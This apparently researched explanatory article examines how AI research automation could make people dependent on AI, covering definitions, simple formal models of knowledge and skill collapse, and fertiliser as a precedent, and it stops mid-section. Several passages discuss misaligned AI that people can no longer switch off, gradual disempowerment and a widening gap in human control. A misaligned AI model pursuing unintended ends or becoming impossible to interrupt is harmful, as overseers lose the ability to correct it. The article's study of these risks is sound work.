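# How AI-driven research and engineering could create dependence on AI, and how to detect it

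## What it means to depend on AI for research and engineering

Scientists and engineers use AI systems to write and test software, analyse data, search for proofs and drug candidates, and draft papers. Companies that build AI do the same, so current AI systems now do part of the work of making the next ones. This is called AI research automation. In much of this work, people could stop using AI and would only go slower, but they depend on it when stopping would cause serious harm because no workable alternative is ready. Dependence can arise because people have lost the ability to work without the system, or because they have built and promised things that need more than people can supply without AI.

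Researchers disagree about how much this dependence matters. Some consider it one of the ways AI could cause a permanent catastrophe. Others see it as the ordinary result of a useful technology, like a modern city's dependence on electricity.

### Reliance, overreliance, dependence and lock-in

Reliance means using an AI system for a task and acting on its output, whether or not one could do without it. Suppose a statistician uses a large language model (LLM), a system that generates text and computer code, to write all her plotting scripts. She relies on it completely for this task but does not depend on it, because without it she would write the scripts herself and lose a few hours a week.

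Overreliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, or that the user ought to have checked. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this behaviour from trust, which is a state of mind. One of its examples is a group of lawyers who filed a court brief containing six citations that an LLM had made up. The lawyers could have looked up the cases but didn't, which was careless but isn't evidence of dependence. Ibrahim and colleagues also describe "overdependence", a slower pattern in which a person keeps substituting the machine's processes for her own judgment and learning, and they note that either problem can occur without the other. This habit differs from dependence as defined above, which concerns what happens when the system stops. A person can have the habit for a year and still recover within a week of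 losing the system.

How often people use an AI system is therefore a poor guide to how much they depend on it. A laboratory might let an AI system plan every experiment but keep a manual procedure that staff practise each month. An outage would delay its work by two days. A chemical plant might consult an AI system only once a month, to recalibrate control software that no employee understands. The plant depends on AI, even though it uses it far less than the laboratory does.

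Lock-in occurs when the cost of switching keeps a user with a technology or supplier even if a better one exists. Suppose a firm has built three years of test suites and data pipelines around one company's model, and moving them would cost more than a better model would save. The firm is locked in to its supplier, but it does not depend on AI if its engineers could still meet every deadline with the methods they used before AI. A firm can also depend on AI without being locked in to a supplier, if it cannot function without AI but can move its work among five suppliers in an afternoon. That firm is protected by substitutability, which is how quickly and fully another supplier, tool or group of people could take over a function.

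### Lost ability and raised need

Suppose an engineering team produced 100 units of work a month before it had AI and produces 180 with it. If the team loses the AI, its output will fall, but the drop from 180 is little evidence of dependence, since losing any useful tool reduces output. To judge whether the team depends on AI, we need to know what level its output falls to and how much it has to deliver.

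If the team's output without AI falls to 70 and it still has to deliver 100 to its customers, it has lost ability, because its people can no longer produce as much as they did before AI. The experienced engineers may have left, or the remaining ones may have stopped practising. If output falls only to 100, the team's skills are intact. It still depends on AI, through raised need, if during the years at 180 it took on commitments that now require 150.

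The two can add up. Write *B* for output before AI, *U* for unaided output after withdrawal, and *N* for what the team must now deliver. Then the shortfall splits into two parts:

*N* − *U* = (*B* − *U*) + (*N* − *B*)

The part *B* − *U* is lost ability and the part *N* − *B* is raised need.

| Unaided output after withdrawal (*U*) | Commitments (*N*) | Shortfall | From lost ability | From raised need |
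|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70 | 100 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 100 | 150 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 70 | 150 | 80 | 30 | 50 |

The split matters because the remedies differ. Practice and training can bring the team from 70 back towards 100, but not to 150. To make up the rest, or do without it, the team needs more people, another source of the same capability, or fewer commitments. A manager who tests her staff without AI, finds them as good as ever and concludes that the team is safe has overlooked the 50 units that they could never have supplied on their own.

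A shortfall also does not necessarily cause serious harm. Losing 50 units of marketing dashboards is an annoyance, but losing 50 units of hospital software could be much worse. A team that produces 70 units in its first month without AI might be back at 95 after half a year of practice, and it was dependent in the meantime only if its commitments could not wait. Raised need can also be a benefit the technology was meant to provide, as when the extra 50 units are scans read for patients who used to go without.

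### What people can come to depend on

So far the example has treated work as a single quantity. But an organisation can depend on AI for several distinct things, and a remedy for one may not help with another. One such organisation could be a company that maintains the control software of an electricity grid.

A company's engineers may have lost *skill*, so that they can no longer find a fault in a program without help. The company can fix that by hiring people who can. But if the company has a million lines of code that an AI system wrote and nobody read, the new engineers will lack *understanding of existing systems*. Even though they are skilled, they would need months of reading before they would risk changing anything. They lack comprehension, the ability of the responsible people to explain, without AI help, what a piece of work does and why.

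Even a company given months to adapt may still depend on AI for the *supply of new results*. If attackers use AI to find weaknesses quickly, the company needs repairs at a similar speed, and people who could write any one repair cannot write forty a week. Research programmes can become dependent in the same way when a factory or a clinic has planned around a steady flow of discoveries. The company may also depend on a *particular supplier*, whose prices, outages and decisions to retire a model it has to accept. A contract with a second supplier would fix that, but the company would be no more able to work without AI than before.

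### Why some researchers count dependence as a catastrophic risk

Dependence on AI could lead to catastrophe, and not only to expensive outages, if it keeps people from switching off an unsafe system. AI systems make errors, and they may also be misaligned, meaning that they act towards ends other than those their developers and users intended. People can switch a system off when other corrections fail, but only if they can manage without it.

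A sensible operator withdraws a faulty system when the expected harm of leaving it running (*H*) is greater than the harm of withdrawing it (*W*). Suppose *W* is 10 in the first year, while the old process still runs alongside the system, and 500 in the sixth, when the old process has gone. A fault with an expected harm of 200 would lead the operator to shut the system down in the first year but not in the sixth. The operator can still shut it down in the sixth year, but leaving it on is the right decision given their position. The same is true of every fault with an expected harm between 10 and 500. In practice, operators are even less likely to withdraw the system, because the harm of stopping is immediate and falls on them, while the harm of continuing is uncertain and may fall on somebody else.

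*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., January 2025) extends this idea from single operators to whole societies. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so people can push back by withholding their labour, money or consent. That leverage shrinks as AI systems take over one role after another because they are cheaper or better, even if no AI system plots against people. Losses in one area make losses in others harder to resist, since economic power buys political influence and politics sets the rules of the economy. The end point is that humans permanently lose influence over their own future.

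This argument holds that institutions come to depend on AI and also stop depending on people. In research, for example, scientists can stop a dangerous project today by refusing to work on it, but could not if AI systems did the work. The argument is theoretical, and its weakest step is from people not being needed to people having no influence. Pensioners contribute little labour, yet many states look after them because they vote and have legal rights. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that voting and rights themselves depend on human participation in the state. No observation settles this, since no society has yet run without needing its people.

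In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) use failure-mode analysis to trace how a harm could develop and which barriers would have to fail. They list human dependence among the reasons an off switch may not suffice. They break permanent disempowerment into three steps: people transfer consequential authority to AI, their meaningful agency erodes, and then they lose every realistic means of getting it back. Each step needs its own evidence. "Delegation alone does not establish this endpoint," they write, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

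Sienicki and Sienicki also express the problem of control as a gap, *G*(*t*) = *C*<sub>AI</sub>(*t*) − *C*<sub>control</sub>(*t*), between what AI systems can do at time *t* and the capacity of people and institutions to understand, constrain and interrupt them. Dependence can widen this gap even if the AI's capabilities don't change, because operators with no fallback are less able to interrupt it. They warn that neither quantity has an agreed measure, and that a widening gap does not by itself show that control has failed. They do not estimate the probability of catastrophe, and their analysis would not support an estimate.

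Expert opinion is one source of probabilities, though it has limits. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 24 AI risks by the Delphi method, in which participants rate, see the group's ratings and reasons, and rate again. Two of the risks are close to dependence. Overreliance and unsafe use ranked 20th for expected severity over five years, but eighth when the experts each picked the three risks that concerned them most. Loss of human agency and autonomy, which covers the delegation of key decisions to AI, was not in the top five on either list. Weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization and dangerous capabilities were in the top five on both. The experts gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, even with cost-effective precautions, though a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic.

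The 20th place is weak evidence about dependence in research and engineering, because the category also covers emotional attachment to chatbots, misplaced trust in medical emergencies and other material dependence, and the experts did not rate these separately. Five years is also a short window for a harm that is expected to build up slowly, and the researchers concede that their severity scale may suit sudden harms better than gradual ones. One panellist did describe this kind of dependence, fearing that people would come to depend so critically on a mass of interacting AI agents that they could not turn it off to find out what was wrong.

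### The case for treating it as normal

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give the best-known statement of the opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that its effects will arrive at the speed at which organisations change. Electricity and the internet are normal technologies in this sense. A new method has to become a product, people have to adopt it, and firms have to rearrange their work around it, which takes much longer than inventing the method. Safety requirements slow this further where mistakes could do serious harm. On this view, a society has years to notice and correct a bad dependence.

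Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that control over AI takes many forms rather than being a single switch. Engineers limit what a system may access, monitor and audit it, and add circuit breakers that stop one function while the rest keep running. The two expect a growing share of human work to consist of specifying and overseeing what AI does. They think firms will want this too, because a poorly controlled system makes too many errors to be good business.

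This argument is persuasive for hospitals and banks. It is less persuasive for AI research automation, where the company that develops a new model also uses it and can start the day it is finished. The point about business incentives also applies only to faults that cost the firm money soon enough for it to notice.

A simpler and stronger objection to the catastrophic argument is that stopping electricity, water treatment or synthetic fertiliser would also cause enormous harm. By the definition above, modern societies already depend on them, mostly through raised need, but hardly anyone regards this as a loss of control. If the inequality between *H* and *W* proved that dependence on AI was dangerous, it would seem to prove that dependence on the power grid was dangerous too.

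The objection shows that *W* was the wrong measure. We should instead measure the disruption caused by the least disruptive remedy that would deal with the fault. When a power station is faulty, engineers disconnect it, run the others harder and repair it. This causes little disruption, even though giving up electricity altogether would cause more than anyone could calculate. The same may well be true of AI, since an operator could return to last year's model, switch to another supplier or remove one permission, and keep most of the benefit.

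The disagreement is largely about whether such partial remedies would work. They fail if the older model and the rival's model share the fault, or if nobody understands the affected work well enough to say which part to disconnect. They may also fail if people rely on AI to look for faults in AI, because the tool for finding the problem may be part of it, a difficulty that doesn't arise with fertiliser. Ibrahim and colleagues point to a related danger when many institutions adopt the same systems, since a shared weakness can turn a local failure into a widespread one.

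The same issue arises on a smaller scale when individuals lose skills. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that becoming slower at mental arithmetic because of calculators is not very worrying, since calculators are highly reliable, the skill is narrow and errors usually do little harm. They think LLMs are different because they are not yet reliably correct across the tasks people give them, and because relying on them could weaken abilities, such as critical reasoning, that people also need for judging everything else. Better systems will reduce the first concern but not the second, which applies with some force to research, where a scientist may stop practising the skill she would need to tell a sound result from a merely plausible one.

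## How faster research turns use into dependence

A laboratory can use AI to speed up its research without becoming dependent on it. It can return to its old pace as long as its people still know the old methods and it has promised nothing that requires the new pace. It can lose one of these conditions in five ways, even when everyone in it behaves sensibly. Two formal models from early 2026 also describe how knowledge or skill could decline until people find it very hard to go back.

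### More output than people can check

Suppose a software team wrote 40 changes a week before it had AI, and its senior engineers could read 50. With AI, the team writes 150 changes a week, but the engineers can still read only 50. If the team accepts every change, it adds 100 unread changes to the product each week. After 50 weeks, the product contains 5,000 changes that nobody has read.

The team could limit its output to 50 changes a week, but it would lose most of the speed it adopted AI to gain. More likely, it has a second AI system read the changes, and then needs AI to check its work as well as to write it. If both systems stopped working, the engineers could still write 40 changes a week, but they would be changing a product they no longer understood.

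Requarth's *AI won't fix a broken system* relays the comparison that using AI to speed up science can be like adding lanes to a motorway when the delay is at the tollbooth. If anything, this understates the problem, because cars have to stop at a tollbooth, while research results can be used without being checked.

Whether people keep checking AI answers depends partly on what they see their colleagues do. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulated 400 people who repeatedly chose between solving a task alone, accepting an AI answer unchecked, and checking it first. When people shared only their experience of the AI's quality, overreliance stayed at about 0.30 on an index that weights errors by severity. When seeing others accept unchecked answers also made people more inclined to do the same, the index rose to about 0.51. Letting people see each other's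 checks reversed the effect. Biswas presents the model as a way to isolate a mechanism, not as a forecast, so it shows only that imitation could be enough to stop people from checking.

### Designs that only AI can adjust

Engineers can also build something that they cannot maintain without AI. Fusion research is a plausible example. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu et al., *Nature*, 2026) mentions AI models that have held complex plasma configurations steady inside fusion reactors. These models learned by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning.

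Suppose engineers design their next reactor around plasma shapes that only such a controller can hold. They have to retrain the controller whenever they replace a magnet or change the wall material. They have lost no ability, because they can still write a conventional controller that would run the old reactor, but it cannot run the new one. This is raised need, which the engineers created when they chose the design.

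Not all AI-designed artefacts have this property. Hao and colleagues also mention that AI has discovered faster ways to multiply matrices, the grids of numbers on which much of computing depends. Once someone has written down such a method, programmers can verify it and use it for decades without any AI. Artefacts create less dependence when people can check and modify them with the tools they already have. Engineers can make that a design requirement, usually with some loss of performance.

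### Fewer tasks for beginners

A new doctoral student in a genetics laboratory might spend her first year cleaning data, rerunning other people's analyses and finding out why a result will not replicate. This work teaches students to recognize faulty results, but once AI does it all in an afternoon, the laboratory no longer needs them to do it. The senior staff learned the old way and can still judge the work, so the laboratory will not notice a shortage of people with that skill for years, until they retire.

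Hao and colleagues used a language model to search 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025, and identified 310,957 that used AI. The teams behind those papers had an average of 1.99 junior scientists, meaning people who had not yet led a project, which was 31% fewer than the 2.89 on other teams. The gap for established scientists was 11%.

These numbers fit the worry but are weak evidence for it. Much of the AI in the sample is older machine learning, which sorts images or fits statistical patterns and could not have done a student's odd jobs. Projects that analyse existing data may also need fewer people than laboratory projects. The juniors who worked with AI became project leaders sooner, after an expected 7.33 years compared with 8.70 for the others. They may have learned faster or become leaders with less training, and publication records can't show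 which.

### Falling behind by abstaining

Suppose two chemistry groups compete for the same grants, and the panel expects about four papers a year. One group adopts AI and publishes twelve. The panel starts to expect eight. The other group is as skilled as ever and still publishes four, but it loses its funding.

The example resembles what Hao and colleagues found. Researchers who adopted AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Ambitious people may be quicker to adopt new tools, which would explain part of the gap. The gap persisted when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, though they concede they could not fully establish cause and effect. The correlation alone may be enough to persuade a young scientist to adopt AI.

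Competition raises the output a laboratory needs to win grants, because panels compare it with its rivals. A laboratory that lost AI alone would lose its grants, but if every laboratory lost AI at once, the panel would soon accept four papers a year again. Asking each laboratory what it would lose without AI and adding up the answers would therefore overstate the loss to science as a whole. The exception is where outsiders have come to rely on the extra output, as patients might on a faster supply of new drugs.

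Companies that develop AI face the same pressure. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that a developer who holds back a product will lose to rivals who do not. A joint agreement would avoid this, but it would need international rules that are hard to write and verify.

### Research moves to problems that suit AI

An earth scientist might choose between mapping land use from millions of satellite images and using a few dozen samples to work out how a rock formation arose. AI helps a great deal with the mapping but hardly at all with the rock formation, so she has good reason to choose the mapping. If most of her colleagues reason the same way, the field shifts toward questions that AI can help answer.

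Hao and colleagues tried to measure this by using a language model to turn each paper's title and abstract into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar topics lie close together. They then drew samples of papers and measured the distance from each sample's centre to the paper furthest from it. They call this distance knowledge extent, and its median was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers. It was smaller for AI papers in all six sciences and in more than 70% of some two hundred subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to engage with one another than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Of the explanations they tested, the availability of data mattered most, while funding priorities and the original impact of a topic hardly mattered.

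The 4.63% is a difference between AI papers and other papers, though Hao and colleagues describe it as a shrinking of the topics that science studies. AI papers make up 0.75% of their sample, too few to have narrowed science as a whole by nearly that much. Knowledge extent also depends on a single outlying paper in each sample, but a second measure, of how evenly papers spread over topics, showed a difference in the same direction.

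Newer AI may not narrow research in the same way. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews two models by the economist Joshua Gans in which moderately capable AI draws scientists towards familiar topics, by making work on them easier, while very capable AI draws them towards novel questions. If these models are right, the data of Hao and colleagues come mostly from the narrowing phase. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), which covers 38.9 million papers from 2010 to 2025, reports the opposite order in medicine, where LLMs first widened the range of research and then narrowed it. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) finds that AI's effect on creativity depends on how scientists adopt it. Given these mixed results, it is too early to treat narrowing as a general law.

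A narrower field becomes dependent on AI only when researchers give up the alternatives. If earth scientists spend twenty years on satellite images, for example, they may stop maintaining rock collections and training students in fieldwork, and nearly all their open questions will involve more data than people could handle without AI.

### A model in which shared knowledge collapses

The routes described so far each concern one team or field. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, a working paper from MIT, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) ask what happens to a community's knowledge when AI gives everyone good personal advice. They distinguish general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from context-specific knowledge, such as a particular patient's symptoms. The two are complements, meaning each is worth more to someone who has the other.

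An engineer who tracks down a rare fault in her own system is paid for the repair, but she usually also learns something that would help other engineers if she shared it. She ignores that benefit when she decides how much effort to make. If AI gives her the repair, she saves that effort, but other engineers lose the chance to benefit from what she would have learned.

In each period of the model every person chooses an effort *e*. In slightly simplified notation, her expected payoff is:

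*U* = *v*·*P*(*X*) + *w*·*P*(*X*)·*P*(*Y*) − *e*<sup>α</sup>/α

Here *X* is the precision of general knowledge, *Y* is the precision of her knowledge of her own case, and *P* is the chance that an estimate of that precision is close enough to be useful. The first term is the value of general knowledge alone, the second is the extra value of having both, and the third is the cost of effort. No term contains *P*(*Y*) alone, because Acemoglu and colleagues assume that knowledge of the case is worth nothing without general knowledge. Her knowledge of the case has three sources:

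*Y* = *y*<sub>0</sub> + λ*e* + τ

She knows *y*<sub>0</sub> anyway, learns λ*e* through effort, and gets τ from AI, so τ is the accuracy of the AI. Since *P* levels off as precision rises, a higher τ makes her own effort less worthwhile. A higher *X* makes it more worthwhile. General knowledge then changes from one period to the next:

1/*X*<sub>next</sub> = *d* + 1/(*X* + *m*·*e*)

Everyone's effort adds *m*·*e*, where *m* is larger if more people pool what they learn. The constant *d* reflects how fast changes in the world make old knowledge obsolete.

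In this basic version, more accurate AI always leaves the community with less general knowledge in the long run. The size of the loss depends on the elasticity of effort, ε = 1/(α − 1), which is roughly the percentage by which people cut their effort when its reward falls by 1%. If ε is below 4, any community that starts with some knowledge settles at the same positive level. Better AI lowers that level but does not create a trap.

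If ε is above 4, a community's knowledge can get trapped at zero. A community that starts below a tipping level learns too little to replace what it forgets. This makes learning even less worthwhile, and its knowledge falls to zero. A community that starts above the tipping level stays at a high level of knowledge. As AI gets more accurate, the tipping level rises and the high level falls until the two meet. Beyond that accuracy, every community ends at zero, however much it knew at the start.

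The number 4 comes from the case where *X* is tiny. The effort needed to keep general knowledge from shrinking is then proportional to *X*<sup>2</sup>, while the effort people choose to make is proportional to *X*<sup>ε/2</sup>. For numbers near zero, a higher power gives a smaller result, so people do too little once ε/2 exceeds 2, which is when ε exceeds 4.

### A worked case

A smaller version, with invented numbers, can be worked by hand. Let shared knowledge *S* run from 0 to 1. AI solves the specific part of a problem with probability *a*. When it fails, the researcher solves it herself with probability *e*, which is her effort. A solution is worth *S*, since people who know more can do more with it. If effort costs *e*<sup>1.5</sup>/1.5, her best choice is *e* = [*S*(1 − *a*)]<sup>2</sup>. Shared knowledge loses 4% each period and gains from effort, with less to gain as it nears its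 maximum:

*S*<sub>next</sub> = 0.96*S* + *e*(1 − *S*)

Solving for the levels at which *S* stays constant gives the following results for a community that starts with plenty of knowledge.

| AI accuracy (*a*) | Effort in the long run | Shared knowledge in the long run | Tipping level | Value per person, after the cost of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
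| 0.4 | 0.27 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |

AI makes people better off until its accuracy reaches about 0.5. Above that, losing shared knowledge hurts them more than better advice helps, and just past 0.6 everything collapses. The trap appears at an elasticity of 2 in this version because forgetting and effort follow simpler rules than in the full model.

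The path to collapse starts with a large improvement. Suppose the community has no AI and then adopts a system with an accuracy of 0.7. The value of its work jumps from 0.29 to 0.68. Shared knowledge then declines slowly, and after about forty periods the work is worth less than it was before AI. By then shared knowledge has dropped from 0.96 to 0.41, and the community depends on the AI to make up for the loss. If people switch the AI off at that point, the value of their work falls at once to 0.02.

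With these numbers, they could still rebuild nearly all their knowledge within six periods. Switching off AI would fail to restore it only if *S* had already fallen below 0.04. The speed of recovery depends on the invented numbers. The large drop when AI is withdrawn is less arbitrary, because it results from letting shared knowledge decline while AI made up for the loss.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that long-run welfare in the full model also rises and then falls with AI accuracy, under a mild condition on how much people initially know about their own case. The peak may be at zero accuracy, in which case any such AI does harm in the long run. They suggest that a regulator could make AI advice less accurate to keep it near the peak, first withholding AI for a while if knowledge has run low. But in very large communities where a trap exists, the best accuracy under their formulas is more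 than 80% of the accuracy that causes collapse, so a modest misjudgment could be disastrous. A safer remedy in the model is to help people pool what they learn, which always raises welfare. Kallel and El Louadi also favour this remedy because it does not require any company to make its product worse.

### What the collapse depends on

The results rest on different assumptions, and a critic who rejects one of them may still have to accept others.

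| Result | Assumptions it needs |
|---|---|
| Better AI leaves less shared knowledge | Effort on one's own case also adds to shared knowledge, and AI does not add enough of its own to compensate |
| Shared knowledge can get stuck at zero | An elasticity above 4, and no source of shared knowledge apart from that effort |
| Every community ends at zero | The same, with AI accuracy above the threshold |
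| AI advice ends up worthless | Advice about a specific case has no value to someone without general knowledge |

The last assumption is doubtful for AI that carries out a whole task. A patient benefits from the right prescription even if she knows no medicine. If the same were true of a community that had lost its medical knowledge, its people could be healthy but completely dependent on AI for treatment.

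Kallel and El Louadi object most fundamentally that the model fixes its two kinds of knowledge in advance, so it can represent the knowledge that AI erodes but not any new kinds that AI creates. They also reject the assumption that AI adds no general knowledge, citing AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins and whose predictions any biologist can use. When they add a term for AI's own discoveries to a simplified version of the model, shared knowledge can rise with AI's accuracy instead of falling. AI could also make human effort go further, for instance by helping a programmer turn a private fix into public documentation.

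Acemoglu and colleagues partly anticipated this. In one extension of their model, AI supplies new general knowledge at a constant rate, so shared knowledge never reaches zero, but more accurate AI advice still reduces it. In another, AI helps people pool their findings, but shared knowledge still dwindles unless this help grows quickly as the AI becomes more accurate. Neither extension covers AI that makes more discoveries of its own as it improves, which is the hope behind AI research automation. If those discoveries grow fast enough, shared knowledge does not collapse.

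But people would still depend on an AI that makes discoveries. They would still make less effort to learn, so the community's knowledge would rest on the AI's discoveries, and withdrawing the AI would stop both its advice and the supply of new knowledge. Someone optimistic about AI's abilities should therefore worry less about collapse while people use AI and more about what would happen if they had to stop.

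Kallel and El Louadi also object that nobody has measured the elasticity. At an elasticity of 4, a 10% cut in the reward for effort would lead people to make about a third less effort, which is a strong reaction. Doctors and engineers probably react less, because they also have licences, reputations, liability and curiosity to motivate them. Someone who only wants a script to run may react more. The elasticity probably varies enough between fields that some could be in danger while others are safe.

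The closest to direct evidence comes from Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions in public. The number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT appeared, relative to comparable platforms. Kallel and El Louadi note that programmers may have stopped working things out, or may have continued to do so in private chats and company documents. They propose comparing teams that receive AI at different times, but acknowledge that this would measure visible contributions, not the elasticity itself. They also expect AI advice to get worse in fields that have passed the threshold, because AI draws on the same shrinking pool of knowledge. Such a decline would be important to observe, but it would not test the original equations, which treat AI's accuracy as fixed.

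Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that everyone in the model is alike and learns only for private gain. In real societies, older people pass on knowledge because they care about those who come after them. Robbins draws on anthropological research that credits grandmothers, who keep providing for the young after their own childbearing years, with a large part in the evolution of long human lives. Senior scientists who write textbooks and correct other people's mistakes play a similar role, and AI advice does not reduce their reasons for doing so. Mathematically, their work resembles the constant stream in the extension above, so zero is no longer a resting point.

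In the worked case, suppose a few such experts add 0.01 to the effort term each period, about 1% of what everyone contributed before AI. With an AI accuracy of 0.7, shared knowledge then settles at one third instead of zero. That is a big effect for so small a group, but work is then worth only 0.23 per person, still less than the 0.29 without AI.

Older experts were once beginners. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a 2025 model by the economist Enrique Ide, in which automating entry-level tasks can harm long-term growth because novices no longer pick up unwritten knowledge from experts. If AI takes the beginners' tasks, the supply of experts runs out a generation later. So Robbins's reply works best where someone deliberately trains successors.

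### A model in which skill collapses

The people in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues stop learning because it no longer pays. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, start instead from how people acquire and lose skills. They have three axioms: people need some existing capability in order to learn more, they need practice, and they forget what they do not use. Let *H* be human capability and *D* the share of tasks that people delegate to AI, both between 0 and 1. With the symbols changed to avoid a clash with those above, capability changes at the rate:

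d*H*/d*t* = *r*(*H* + *h*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *f*·*H*·*D*

The first term is learning, at a rate *r*. It depends on existing capability and on the tasks people still do themselves, and the small constant *h* lets them start again from nothing. The second term is forgetting, at a rate *f*. Delegation changes at the rate:

d*D*/d*t* = *D*(1 − *D*)[*g*(*K* − *H*) + *p*·*D*]

People delegate more when the AI's capability, *K*, exceeds their own and when they see others delegating. Their sensitivity to the capability gap is *g*, and the strength of others' influence is *p*.

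While *K* is below 1, the equations have two stable outcomes. In one, people keep all their skills and delegate nothing, and in the other they delegate everything and have no skills. A society's starting point determines which one it reaches. When *K* reaches 1, the skilled outcome stops being stable.

The paper's headline threshold is lower, at about 0.85, and comes from simulations. Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 steps, with random variation. Average final capability was above 0.80 when *K* was below 0.80, but only 0.59 at a *K* of 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.95. The random variation pushed people across the boundary between the two outcomes. When the researchers changed other parameters, the threshold ranged from about 0.82 to 0.92.

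The simulated people all started with a capability of around 0.8 and delegated about a tenth of their tasks. The outcome depends on these starting values, so different ones could well have produced a different threshold. The researchers also estimate *K* for real systems by dividing AI scores on exams and coding tests by expert scores, which gives 0.86 for GPT-4 in 2023 and 0.94 to 0.96 for the later models they list. These are upper bounds, as the researchers accept, because an AI can do as well as a doctor on a medical exam and still be unable to do a doctor's job.

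The calibration does little to support the threshold. For each of four fields (education, endoscopy, navigation and aviation), Park and colleagues took one measured decline in performance and chose the forgetting rate that reproduced it. One free number can always reproduce one observation, so the four fits do not test the equations. The inputs are also rough. For aviation, the researchers treated a 38% failure rate among pilots on a task as a 38% loss of capability.

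They then fitted the capability equation to school mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The fit is close with only three parameters, but almost all the scores predate widespread chatbot use, and the researchers used internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. They also took the adoption figures from outside the model, so they did not test the delegation equation, which the threshold depends on. They describe the threshold as a hypothesis.

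Park and colleagues' boldest claim is that recovery is far slower than loss. In other simple models of decay, people recover once the AI is gone, but Park and colleagues expect those who have fallen below the boundary to stay there. They write that after a decade of delegation, a society might need centuries of practice to recover.

The paper's own equation gives a milder result. If people stop delegating entirely, *D* is zero, the forgetting term vanishes, and capability rises from any starting point. With the simulation's values of 0.05 for *r* and 0.01 for *h*, climbing from zero to half of full capability takes about 92 time units. Losing half of full capability under total delegation takes about 14 if people forget at the same rate of 0.05, so recovery takes six or seven times as long. The paper gives a recovery time of 77.8 units in one place and about 2,000 in another.

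The recovery time in years depends on the learning rate *r*. The paper uses 0.05 in the simulations, 1.0 in the four field comparisons and 0.013 from the school scores. Recovery time is inversely proportional to *r*, so recovery takes about 77 times as long at the lowest of these values as at the highest. To find out whether a real laboratory could recover, someone would have to measure how fast its people relearn.

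The asymmetry depends on the axiom that people need existing skill to learn more. This is plausible for a society that has lost every expert, book and teacher in a subject, but much less so for a firm, which can hire people or send staff on a course. The constant *h* represents such outside help. When Park and colleagues raised it from 0.01 to 0.25, recovery time fell from 77.8 units to 28.0. They sensibly conclude that societies should maintain training programmes, documentation and apprenticeships even for skills that AI has taken over.

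Regular practice also helps in the simulations, though less than the abstract suggests. At a *K* of 0.90, requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks without AI left them with 92% more capability than they would otherwise have had, but this was still only 0.31 instead of 0.16, where 1 is full competence. Keeping their capability above 0.5 required them to do two fifths of their tasks without AI.

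Park and colleagues also consider the objection that people who delegate one skill can spend the time on another. When they extend their model to two skills, total capability rises slightly if people invest all the time they save in the second skill, but only while AI is poor at that skill. Once AI is good at both, people lose both. Kallel and El Louadi would answer that technologies also create new skills, as calculators raised the level of mathematics that people expect of mathematicians. The two-skill model can't represent this because its list of skills is fixed.

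## What earlier technologies show about dependence

Neither model of decline shows how long a real organisation would need to recover, but past technologies offer some evidence. For each, it helps to ask what people could no longer do without it, how long a substitute would take, what signal came first, and who acted on it.

### Synthetic fertiliser

Plants need nitrogen in a reactive form and cannot directly use the nitrogen gas in the air. Farmers once got reactive nitrogen mostly by recycling manure and crop waste, and industry mined it as Peruvian guano and Chilean saltpetre. In 1908 the German chemist Fritz Haber patented a way to make ammonia, a reactive form, from nitrogen gas and hydrogen, and Carl Bosch then developed it on an industrial scale. Erisman et al. (2008), in *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world*, estimate that fertiliser made this way fed 44% of the world's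 people in 2000 and 48% in 2008. Our World in Data's *World population fed by synthetic nitrogen fertilizers* (2026) applies the 48% share to later years, so its figures after 2008 reflect population growth, not new measurements.

Dependence on synthetic nitrogen is an unusually pure case of raised need, because farmers have become more capable but have far more people to feed. Erisman et al. estimate that a hectare of arable land supported 1.9 people in 1908 and 4.3 in 2008. If 48% of those 4.3 depend on synthetic nitrogen, farmers without it could still support about 2.2 people per hectare, which is more than in 1908.

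The 48% figure depends on a counterfactual assumption that other improvements would have raised productivity by 20% between 1950 and 2000. It is also not a forecast of how many people would starve in a fertiliser shortage, because people could waste less fertiliser and eat less meat. Farmers used about 100 million tonnes of synthetic nitrogen in 2005, but only 17 million tonnes reached people in crops, dairy products and meat.

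Synthetic fertiliser could not easily be replaced with another source of nitrogen. Our World in Data's *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed?* (2017) considers two alternatives, legumes and manure. Beans and other legumes add nitrogen to the soil but yield much less than cereals. Farmers have so much manure today partly because synthetic fertiliser grows the feed for their animals, so if fertiliser ran out, the supply of manure would shrink too.

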